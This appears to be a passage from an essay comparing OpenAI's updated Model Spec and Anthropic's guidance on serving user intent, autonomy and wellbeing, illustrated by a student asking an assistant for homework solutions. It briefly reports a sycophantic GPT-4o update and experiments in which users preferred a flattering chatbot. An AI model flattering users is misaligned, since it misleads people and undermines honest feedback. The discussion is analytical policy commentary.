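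The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives more weight to people's goals. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganises its guidance around five values and says that models need to go beyond interpreting specific instructions. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI describes as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". Another value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to work out what someone intends. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the changes.

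In their current documents, both companies ask the model to consider the purpose behind a request, and both treat the user's independence as important. The clearest difference is that Anthropic names the user's long-term wellbeing as something to weigh, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on intent and the ability to choose. A student who wants to fail the course without interference from the model would probably prefer OpenAI's wording.

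Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they don't show what the model should do in hard cases. Edelman and colleagues make a related complaint about all documents of this kind, citing an earlier Model Spec and Anthropic's constitutional method as examples. They argue that without a structure relating the principles to one another, a model has to reinterpret them in each new situation and may do so inconsistently. OpenAI defends its approach by arguing that people can read, criticise and revise a written document, which they couldn't do if the model worked everything out from a few broad aims.

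A document that states the right aim also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models should work to understand the user's goals and give critical feedback when appropriate. Two months later, it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

### Answering the student

If the student asks for the solution and says nothing else, the proposals mostly allow the assistant to give it to her. A good assistant might add an explanation or ask whether the exercise is practice for something. Only a system that aimed directly at her interests would have a strong reason to withhold the solution, and even that system would have to consider her autonomy.

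If she has said that she wants to learn, the answers differ less. Informed preferences, the norms of a good assistant, thick models and both companies' documents all give the assistant a reason to start with an explanation or a hint, and to say openly that it is doing so. No one has to decide what is good for her, because she stated the goal herself.

Sometimes a third party decides which goal counts. Suppose the student's university builds the assistant and tells it to give only hints. Under OpenAI's ranking, the university is the developer, so its instruction overrides her request. Askell and Carlsmith similarly ask Claude to respect reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. OpenAI gives developers this freedom partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors. That may spare the student a needlessly strict tutor, but a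 good tutor could also lose out, because people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues preferred the chatbot that flattered them.

The answers differ most when she contradicts herself. On Monday she tells the assistant, "Only give me hints, whatever I say later." At midnight on Thursday she asks for the solution. Parfit's distinction favours Monday's request, if it reflects what she wants for the whole course. Pettigrew would weigh what she wants at both times. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same person, which favours Thursday's request. The 2026 guidance on using memories and context could give Monday's request more influence. Anthropic's respect for autonomy also suggests that the assistant should object once and then comply, but its test of reflection favours Monday's request.

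There is a case for following either request. She was calmer when she made Monday's, and she made it because she expected Thursday's. But by Thursday she may have learned something, for example that she is ill or that the exercise no longer counts. An assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by asking her on Monday what it should do if she changes her mind. She might want one reminder, a ten-minute delay, or a refusal until the morning. Whatever she picks, she will have set the limit on her later choices herself. Most people will never give such an instruction, so somebody at the company or the university still has to choose the default.
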